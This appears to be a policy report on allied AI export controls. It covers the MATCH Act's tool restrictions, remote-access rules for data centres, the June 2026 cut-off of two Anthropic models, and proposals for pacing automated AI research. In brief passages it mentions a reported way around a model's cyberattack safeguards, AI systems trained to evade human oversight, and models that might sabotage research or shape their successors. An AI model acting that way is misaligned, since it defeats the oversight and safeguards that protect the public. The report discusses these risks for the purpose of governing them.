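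2. Meanwhile, the United States asks every allied country that makes such tools to refuse to sell them to any customer in China, with an exception for some foreign-owned factories. It also asks allies to refuse nearly all supplies and servicing for the listed factories.
3. After 150 days, officials either certify that all these allies have complied or give Congress a list of those that have not.
4. The United States then applies its own controls to tools and parts exported from the countries on that list.

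The list of tools must cover every DUV immersion machine, including the ASML models that align patterns less precisely, which the Dutch rules of 2023 left out. Servicing includes remote help, software updates and training as well as repairs.

The bill's legal reach resembles that of the December 2024 version of the foreign direct product rule, under which a single chip can bring a foreign machine under American law. Any amount of controlled American content would be enough too. The bill also lets officials restrict what foreign companies may do with essential American components. ASML would find such restrictions hard to evade because its American subsidiary Cymer makes the light sources for many of its DUV machines in San Diego.

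If an ally on the list adopts its own controls, American officials may lift theirs for that country, as they did in 2022 for partners that matched the Russia controls. They must reimpose the American rules within 60 days if they decide that the ally has weakened its controls. The exception for foreign-owned factories covers existing plants in China, which would protect those of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

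#### How long allies would have

Press reports give different deadlines because Congress has worked on several versions of the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a longer one in April, based on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The Senate version below is the amendment senators wrote for the annual defence bill.

| | House bill as introduced | House committee version | Senate amendment |
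|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match the controls | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days | 240 days |
| Extra test before American rules apply | None | None | Officials must find that diplomacy has failed and delay would do material harm |

Both House texts let officials extend the deadline only if an ally is taking verifiable steps towards equivalent controls, and require them to report what they have done to stop China from stockpiling tools in the meantime. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan had no public safeguard of this kind.

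In 2023, Japan took 177 days to go from the understanding to controls in force, and the Netherlands took 217. At that pace, if they had agreed on the first day, both would have missed a 150-day deadline and met a 240-day one. But the Dutch imposed new controls overnight in 2024, so a government that wanted to comply could probably do so in time, at least if it was adding machines to an existing list.

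#### The defence bill

The sponsors sought to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Leaders of both chambers agreed to include it. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks.

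Congress had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Eastland's sources said negotiators had changed the MATCH Act very little, except in one way that helps toolmakers. Companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so. How much this helps ASML depends on how many licences Washington grants.

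The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, intended to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. By then, his best hope might be lenient enforcement, because congressional leaders had already settled what they wanted in the package.

### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the bill say that American toolmakers have given up Chinese sales that foreign competitors can still make. FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, calls this the "allied gap" in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The Vandenberg Coalition's *Primer* (2026) makes the same point about buyers and resellers in allied countries and connects it to AI, because China needs chips to develop and run advanced systems. The House text also lists a level playing field for American companies among its aims.

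The sales figures support their claim that the gap is real. Chinese factories have 340 or more DUV machines, according to one estimate that Hindustan Times cites, over twice as many as at the end of 2023. Many of the machines therefore arrived after the Dutch and Japanese had tightened their rules. SMIC uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors.

It is less clear how much those machines help China make AI chips. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable with this method, compared with a normal 80%. David Dai of Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. Sponsors could reply that more machines would still produce more chips, even with a wasteful process. Stopping new sales would then limit the number of AI chips China makes, but would probably not limit their quality more than existing controls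 already do.

Ricketts, the lead sponsor in the Senate, told Politico that he would not accept changes to protect European industry. He called Communist China the greatest threat to Western civilisation and said that the United States and its allies must stop arming it, Digi24 reports.

### What the Dutch, the French and the EU object to

The Dutch government objects most strongly to the idea that Washington would decide for it. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far" and would put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. The day before, during a visit to Beijing, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had said that his government was focused on preventing the bill from passing.

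The Dutch prefer to decide each licence application on its merits, and they argue that export controls work best when countries adopt them willingly. In early December, Dutch members of parliament argued in a letter to Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it aims to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

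EU trade ministers discussed the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that allies should coordinate their controls rather than impose them on one another, and that the EU already had effective ones. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered, tv3.lt reports. The EU has had a law for such disputes since 2023, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets it restrict trade with a country that puts economic pressure on its members. In private, though, Šefčovič asked ministers to be discreet to avoid provoking Washington, according to Digi24.

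Washington could answer the complaint about lost sales with money or a longer deadline, but the objection to taking orders would remain even if the controls cost the Netherlands nothing. Dutch opposition grew in 2026 even though China's share of ASML's sales was already shrinking, which suggests that sovereignty matters a good deal to the Dutch.

### Whether compulsion works

Washington has already compelled the Dutch once, on a smaller scale, and it worked fairly well. In 2023 it began requiring American licences for exports of two ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to certain Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own controls to those machines. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary by the Trump supporter amuse on X, ASML told shareholders that it would now apply for those licences to The Hague instead of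 Washington. If an ally's companies will face restrictions anyway, its government may well prefer to write the rules and decide on the licences itself.

Companies also tend to comply with American law even when their own country's law doesn't require it, as TSMC did when it dropped Huawei as a customer. ASML could hardly risk losing American parts and customers such as Intel to keep a fifth of its sales.

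The United States' power to compel an ally has limits. American officials cannot easily inspect shipments from Rotterdam or check who repairs a machine in Shanghai without local help, which is partly why they left enforcement of the Russia controls to partners. Over several years, foreign toolmakers could replace American components to escape American jurisdiction. An ally under pressure might also share less intelligence, or reject the next request even if it agreed with the purpose.

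The threat is also weaker because the White House and Congress disagree. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed the MATCH Act and two related chip bills. Digi24, citing Politico, quotes a senior European official as saying that when EU officials complained, the administration replied that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it. Sjoerdsma has said that, if the bill passes, the Dutch will ask the administration not to enforce it. Allies have an incentive to wait if they think the president might agree not to enforce it.

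The pro-Trump commentary opposes the bill for a different reason. It points out that the president already has most of the powers the bill describes, and that under current law he need only seek comparable allied controls "to the extent possible". A fixed test of equivalence would prevent him from accepting a weaker control in exchange for something else. After an acceleration warning, a president could extend American rules to foreign tools by regulation without waiting for the MATCH Act's deadlines, and the rules could take effect as quickly as the tool controls of October 2022 did.

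Pressure is probably Washington's fastest way to stop a particular allied export, but it is a poor way to build a coalition that has to agree on many measures over several years.

### Rewarding allies: the AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration published a rule that used access to American AI chips as a reward. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion ranked countries in three tiers:

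- Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries faced a limit of roughly 50,000 advanced processors each until the end of 2027. A government could double its limit by agreeing to align its export controls and technology security with Washington's.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them.

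The big American cloud companies could build data centres abroad under a general authorisation, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the top tier. The United States would therefore have had influence over where the world's computing power went, including in allied countries.

The reward for aligning was large, because a country with AI ambitions needs the chips, but it was largest for the countries whose help Washington needed least. The Netherlands and Japan were already in the top tier and had little more to gain, while most countries in the middle tier made neither advanced chips nor the tools for them. The ranking also split the EU's single market, because only ten of the 27 member states were in the top tier. The European Commission objected on the day Washington announced the framework.

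Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, partly because it would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The tiers never operated, so nobody knows whether the promise of more chips would have led governments to tighten their controls. Allies do have a reason to discount such offers, because the Trump administration withdrew this one four months after the previous administration made it.

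### A voluntary pact: Pax Silica

The Trump administration launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce reliance on China. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the early members. The Netherlands attended the launch but waited so it could sign with its European partners. Gore-Langton reports that Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands on 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission.

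Members have promised rather little. In the declaration and the State Department's summary of it, they agree to look for joint investments, build trusted networks and data centres, and protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from undue access or control by countries of concern. That protection could include export controls, but each member decides what counts as protection. The pact sets no deadline for controlling any particular item and no penalty for a member that does nothing.

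This vagueness is probably why so many countries were able to join. Sjoerdsma signed during a trip to Washington made mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. His government hoped that acting as a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. By December this had not worked. The House texts base an ally's treatment on its controls and give no credit for belonging to such a pact.

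After an acceleration warning, Pax Silica could still be a useful place to talk, since it includes most of the countries that make chips and tools. It already treats AI as part of economic security, and its officials know one another. The Trade and Technology Council played a similar role before the Russia controls, though it had a working group devoted to export controls. Pax Silica members would have to negotiate every measure from the start.

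### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The following month the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case decisions. Eastland notes that the H200 is only one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It scores about 15,800 on the EU control list's measure of computing power, and the list's 2025 entry starts at 6,000. A European company would therefore need a licence to send China chips much weaker than the ones Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell there.

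Tool controls are meant to stop China making advanced AI chips, but the United States was selling it good ones, which makes it harder to ask the Dutch to give up tool sales. IO+ reports that critics of the MATCH Act point to this inconsistency, and that two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis from the Netherlands and Bernd Lange from Germany, think selective enforcement could erode European trust. Park also says that disagreements within the Trump administration over an earlier chip, the H20, made American efforts less credible.

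Supporters of the sales can argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and take customers from Huawei. Even if that is right, ASML makes the same argument for selling DUV machines, and Washington has not accepted it from the Dutch.

It is hard to know how much the decision has changed allied policy. The Dutch and the EU mostly cite sovereignty and commercial harm as their reasons for opposing the MATCH Act, and they would probably have opposed it even without the decision. The sales may also be ending. According to Eastland, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The defence package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Trump has said he supports keeping those chips from China.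 As Eastland describes it, the ban would not cover the weaker H200.

The decision to license H200 chips for China undid some of the credibility Washington had gained by restricting its own companies first in October 2022. If the United States issued an acceleration warning while still licensing such chips for China, allies could reasonably ask how seriously it took its own evidence. It would lose little by ending the licences now that Nvidia has stopped the sales, and it would not need any ally's consent.

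## Can access to cloud computing and AI models be cut off across borders?

The United States can cut foreigners off from American AI models within a day. It did so in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer. In November the department began requiring licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Both steps rest on contestable readings of American law, and few allies have comparable powers. Neither step affects models whose weights anyone can already download.

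### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on dual-use exports, lets the government control the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology. When a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, it sends in data and instructions and gets results back, but the chips stay in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that a company providing computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale.

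Businesses grew up around this gap. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East that rent advanced chips to customers in countries such as China, where the chips could not be sent without a licence. In October 2023 the bureau restricted the export of chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not say whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, so the import figures overstate the rental trade.

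AI models fit export law even less well. When someone in Paris sends a request to a model running on a server in the United States, the answer crosses the Atlantic but the model does not. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the model's weights, the act of running it, or the capability it gives the user. Export law has long covered software and technical data sent electronically, so officials could plausibly treat sending the weights abroad as an export. It is much harder to say what a company exports when its model answers a question from abroad.

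### What American law covers now

#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been trying to close the gap since 2024. An early version of the Remote Access Security Act stalled in the Senate, but the House passed a new one by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the trade-law article *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network, if the commerce secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

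The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, applies to any "foreign person", so a future administration could also use it against customers in allied countries. One supporter described it more narrowly, telling the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The same supporter's examples of dangerous uses included training AI systems that evade human oversight, which is close to the subject of the British warning of November 2026.

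Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this version defines cloud services too narrowly. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November 2026, and it is not among the three chip bills that Eastland reported in early December as part of the annual defence package. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, so if the bill misses that package, its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

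#### The November rule on data centres

The administration issued a rule without waiting for Congress. It took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security filed it for public inspection. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to a large amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted too.

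The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", the sum of the chips' ratings on the bureau's standard measure. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. The rule also applies if a data centre uses the chips to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

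The most unusual part covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre abroad starts serving restricted customers above the threshold, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it did not import the chips. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The bureau decides applications case by case, with no general presumption of refusal. It exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

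The rule also makes chip exporters responsible for enforcing customer checks at foreign data centres. They must keep records of how each data centre identifies its customers, including whether those customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US government has no inspectors in most of these data centres, but it can make future chip deliveries depend on the information they provide.

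The rule's legal footing is uncertain for two reasons. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and then issued the rule without the act. The bureau also now says that its 2023 restrictions already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power, and it tells companies that broke them to come forward. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable". A company with enough money at stake could challenge the bureau in court on either point.

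The rule also has a large gap. It applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case because it depends on where the user is, regardless of whether the chip has moved.

### Whether allies could restrict cloud services themselves

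Most allies would struggle to copy the American rule, because their controls on services cover at most weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. Renting chips to a Chinese laboratory for general AI research fits neither category easily. Britain's dual-use rules are based on the EU's and probably have similar limits.

An ally could reinterpret its existing law, as the United States did for chip production in 2022, and the EU could use sanctions if every member state agreed. Cloud companies could also restrict access voluntarily, as some did in Russia.

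Governments may find it simpler to regulate data centres as businesses on their own territory, since they would not have to define what counts as an export. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Officials would then know where the large clusters were, but the rule would not stop anyone from renting the chips.

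Allies also have less need for their own law while their data centres run on American chips, because the November rule already applies to those chips wherever they are. But relying on that rule would let Washington decide which customers a French or Japanese data centre could serve. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face consequences such as import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

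### How Anthropic came to switch off two models

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The company offered Fable to the public with safeguards against misuse and gave a smaller group access to Mythos, which had some of those safeguards removed. In June, a researcher at Amazon found what looked like a way around Fable's safeguards that could help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

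On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular transactions. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

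The government's reasons are still disputed. Anthropic called the weakness narrow, said other models on the market behaved the same way, and complained that it had received no detailed written justification. Hoefer notes that a security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive. According to one report, officials also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue. The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

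The legal grounds were also new. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which fits poorly with a ban that covered a hospital in Denmark. A Lawfare analysis cited by Woodward and Rogoyski called the ban the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running AI model.

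The government relaxed the ban in stages:

- On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the government had approved a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed off.
- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
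- On 1 July international users got Fable back, with tighter safeguards.

Cutting off access to the models took a day, but deciding who could safely have them back took between two and three weeks. An allied agreement could shorten that second period, because most of the work was sorting users.

The case also shows that, after an acceleration warning, this kind of control would stop a rival from using the newest American model in its own AI research or learning from the model's answers. It would do little to slow the American developer, which could keep using the model internally, although in June the company's foreign staff could not. Barring foreign researchers from a laboratory's best model would slow its work, but in an arbitrary way that depended on its employees' nationalities.

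Governments may not need direct orders to limit access. On the day of the second letter, another AI developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners and had told the government who they were.

### How allies reacted

The US government at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and that their contracts usually gave them no remedy. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

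Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at a British university, compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia and China also built or revived their own, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. On this view, allies now know that Washington can do what it did in June, and they will look for alternatives to American AI even if it never does so again.

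The comparison is more persuasive about motives than results. Europe could build a navigation system once and then maintain it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training a leading AI model has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a country that caught up once would soon fall behind again. They conclude that most states can realistically control where and how models run but cannot keep pace with the leaders in training them. They recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, pool regional capacity and keep open-weight models in reserve.

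There is less evidence of what allies have done since June than of what they have said. But their reaction could still matter to Washington, because an ally that moved its public services to European or Chinese models would be less exposed to the next American cut-off and have less reason to join one.

### What an agreed cut-off would need

The June letter and the November rule are the only American models for a joint measure, and their differences would matter to allies.

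| | June letter to Anthropic | November rule on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Giving foreigners access to two AI models | Supplying or using advanced chips abroad to serve restricted customers above a threshold |
| Whom it targeted | Every foreign person | Companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another listed country |
| Notice for existing users | None | 90 days |
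| Exemptions at the start | None | Commercial recommendation systems |
| Published text | No | Yes |

#### Shared customer checks

Under a joint measure, governments would need to pool what cloud companies know about their customers. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres in ten countries. Each data centre would be below the American threshold, so none would need a licence, yet the developer would have 7,000 chips. Scattered chips are poorly suited to one large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but they could run many small experiments, or many copies of an AI researcher, at the same time. A control aimed at AI research automation would therefore have to count a customer's total across providers, which no single provider can see.

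Providers would also have to check who is behind an intermediary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped to provide restricted chips to China. A provider that checked only the name on the contract would have seen a Singaporean company. Allied governments could give providers a common list of companies and owners to refuse, and require them to report large customers whose ownership they can't establish. Cloud companies would probably object to giving customer records to foreign governments, so each provider might report only to its own government, which would then share the totals.

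#### Exemptions for allies

The exemption for partner countries in the 2022 Russia controls is a workable template. If Japan applied the same customer checks under its own law, data centres in Japan would not need American licences. Japan would first need the legal power to impose those checks.

For AI models, the exemption would have to use a test that companies can apply. The June letter depended on nationality, but an AI company may know which business is paying for an account without knowing the citizenship of each employee who uses it. The November rule's test, where a company has its headquarters, is easier to check but also easier to evade with a shell company, and it would not catch an individual working for a hostile government under a false name. For most commercial users, these weaknesses are probably acceptable, because the alternative in June was to disconnect everyone.

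#### Notice

Allied users would want advance notice of a cutoff, but notice also helps the target. Chinese chipmakers had months to buy Dutch and Japanese tools before the controls of 2023 took effect. A rival can't stockpile access to an AI model in quite the same way, but it could use its last days of access to collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

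Governments could deal with this by giving notice privately. If Washington told allied governments and a short list of essential users a day or two ahead, they could switch to other systems before the public, including the target, knew. Some of them would leak, and a longer list would make that more likely. For data centres, the 90 days in the November rule look reasonable in ordinary circumstances, because customers hold contracts and stored data there and the chips remain under the owner's control. But a customer could finish a large training run in 90 days, which would matter if an acceleration were expected within months.

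#### Continuity for critical users

Losing access to the models could endanger some allied users, especially those who defend hospitals, banks and power grids against cyberattack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that over eighteen months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Defenders benefit from the same abilities. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a serious flaw, known only to attackers, in the widely used database engine SQLite, in time for its developers to fix it. A cut-off would make an ally less safe if its defenders lost their tools while attackers kept using other models.

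American operators of critical infrastructure were the first users to regain access to Mythos in June. Under an agreed system, each ally would have an equivalent list of named organisations and accounts ready before any cut-off. Each list would have to stay short, because a hostile group could try to steal any account on it.

Everyone else would need a fallback. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout June, so businesses whose software could switch to it may have lost some quality but kept the service. Mondaq's alert advised companies to check which of their tools used the restricted models, since some systems adopt the newest version automatically. Governments could ask their agencies to test an older model in advance, which is cheap and needs no agreement with Washington.

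Allies would also want to know what would end a cut-off. The June letter followed no published criteria, and the restrictions ended after a review that outsiders could not follow. A joint measure could restore access once a specific condition was met, such as a fix that both the American and British testing institutes had checked. Washington might refuse because it would give up some freedom to act alone. But agreeing would make allies more likely to keep using American models, and Washington's influence over those allies depends on their doing so.

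### Why open weights limit any cut-off

A government can order a company to stop answering requests to an AI model, but it cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have copied. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

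Open-weight AI models pose the same problem, and they are getting better. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The British and American testing institutes jointly assessed its hacking ability, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best closed models gained full control of the target program for about 20, and Kimi K3 for none.

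So in July a cut-off would still have denied an attacker something valuable, though less than if the only alternative had been a weak model. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer of those models could do. The tests also measured hacking, not AI research, where the gap could be wider or narrower.

Running a model with published weights still takes chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes one byte, a single copy fills the memory of about 35 H100 chips. A restricted company that rented just under the November threshold could hold about 20 copies without anyone needing a licence. With a lower threshold, allies could reduce the number of copies a rival runs abroad, though they could not stop it from having the model. The Diffusion Framework's control on model weights, which the November rule deleted, would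 not have helped because it covered only closed models.

Allies could agree not to let their own companies publish the weights of models above some level of ability. That would not bind Moonshot or other Chinese developers, whose open models allied governments might turn to if Washington cut off their access. According to a Peterson Institute analysis cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, Beijing could also restrict future releases, for instance after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Allies could still run the versions they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind newer models.

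## What limits could allies place on computing within their own borders?

To slow their own developers, allies could require companies to report large AI workloads, order data centres to pause some of them, cap the computing that goes into research or training, and register AI chips so that inspectors know where they are. Reporting, pauses and simple caps need little new technology. Checking that other countries keep to the same limits is harder, and the most reliable methods are probably a few years away. A cap would achieve little without the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

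Governments would have to take part even if the companies wanted to slow down. According to the law firm briefing *AI Pacing Agreements*, from Holland & Knight, American competition law could treat a joint slowdown by rival laboratories as an agreement to restrict output. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, though not all of them wanted to use those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

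### Reporting large workloads

Officials can't limit work they don't know about, so most proposals start with reporting. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a government could tighten its rules on training runs, the long computations that produce new models. At first, developers would notify the government before any run above a set size. The usual threshold when he wrote was 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, and eventually a regulator would have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches. Data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on how customers used their chips, to expose any undeclared large run.

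A threshold for single training runs would miss much of the work that an acceleration warning concerns, because developers can split automated AI research into many small jobs. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes a related shift, in which developers put more of their computing into inference, meaning running a model after its initial training. Some of that inference may happen inside the laboratory as part of further training. A reporting rule would therefore have to cover a developer's total research computing as well as its largest runs.

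### Pausing particular workloads

Chan and colleagues suggest pausing workloads as part of incident procedures that governments would draw up with data-centre operators and AI companies. They do not specify what would trigger a pause or who would order it.

A workable version would probably have four steps:

1. Developers label any job in which AI systems carry out AI research.
2. Operators keep a record of these jobs and practise stopping them.
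3. When the government orders a pause, the operator saves the state of each job and suspends it, while services for ordinary customers keep running.
4. The job restarts once the developer meets a condition, such as better monitoring of its automated researchers.

A pause on AI research would require few orders, because five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. But those companies also develop AI, so some would be pausing their own research. A pause would also depend on honest labeling of computing jobs, because an operator can see that its chips are busy without knowing whether they are running an experiment or serving customers. Chan and colleagues suggest that some automated research systems should run only on isolated networks. This would make a pause simpler, because that research would already be separate from other work.

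### Capping research compute

The AI Futures Project, an American research group, has put numbers on several possible caps. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose four rules for American developers:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models. One way to enforce this is to make them spend 100% of their computing on external inference, which means running existing models for outside users.
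- **Minimum shares.** Companies spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing on external inference and 25% on safety research that they publish.
- **An age limit.** Companies use AI models for AI research only if the models finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
- **A risk cap.** Companies keep the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster below a set level, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

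They would introduce the rules roughly in this order, choosing either the minimum shares or the age limit.

The minimum shares would leave at most 5% of a company's computing for everything else, including unpublished research and the training of new models. For the 25% share for published research, auditors would check that the company had published the code and results, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't need to decide whether a project improved safety or capabilities, which is often unclear. A company would have little reason to hide capabilities research in this share, because competitors could read it. The government would also measure how fast models were improving and adjust the shares.

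The age limit targets the feedback loop more directly. If a developer finished a better model in January, it could not use that model to help build the next one until October. The delay would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that it would be hard to say when a model's training ends, and developers do often keep modifying models after the main training run.

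Lifland and colleagues think the risk cap would be the best rule if assessors could apply it well, since it would reward a company for choosing a safer method even if that method was only a tenth as efficient. But it would take longer to prepare and would rest on subjective judgements. The example cap of 1% a month is also not very cautious, as it adds up to a risk of about 11% over a year.

#### Legal power and access

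Lifland and colleagues say the US government could require pacing today with little setup. Commenters on the blog replied that no federal statute mentions compute allocation or capability caps, and that ordinary rule-making often takes 12 to 24 months. One answered that Congress can pass emergency laws within days. These are readers' opinions, not legal advice. Commenters also noted that Anthropic can withdraw the employee-level access it has given METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and auditors enforcing a cap would need the same right in every country that adopted it.

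#### The international version

Lifland and colleagues say their rules could also work internationally, with some differences. The group's earlier international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would give governments much more control over hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register with their governments and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, either the United States or China could use software on the chips to stop them at any time.

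Plan A starts with an agreement between the United States and China, which Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes as a pause of a couple of years. But Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start with American rules and extend them abroad as early as possible.

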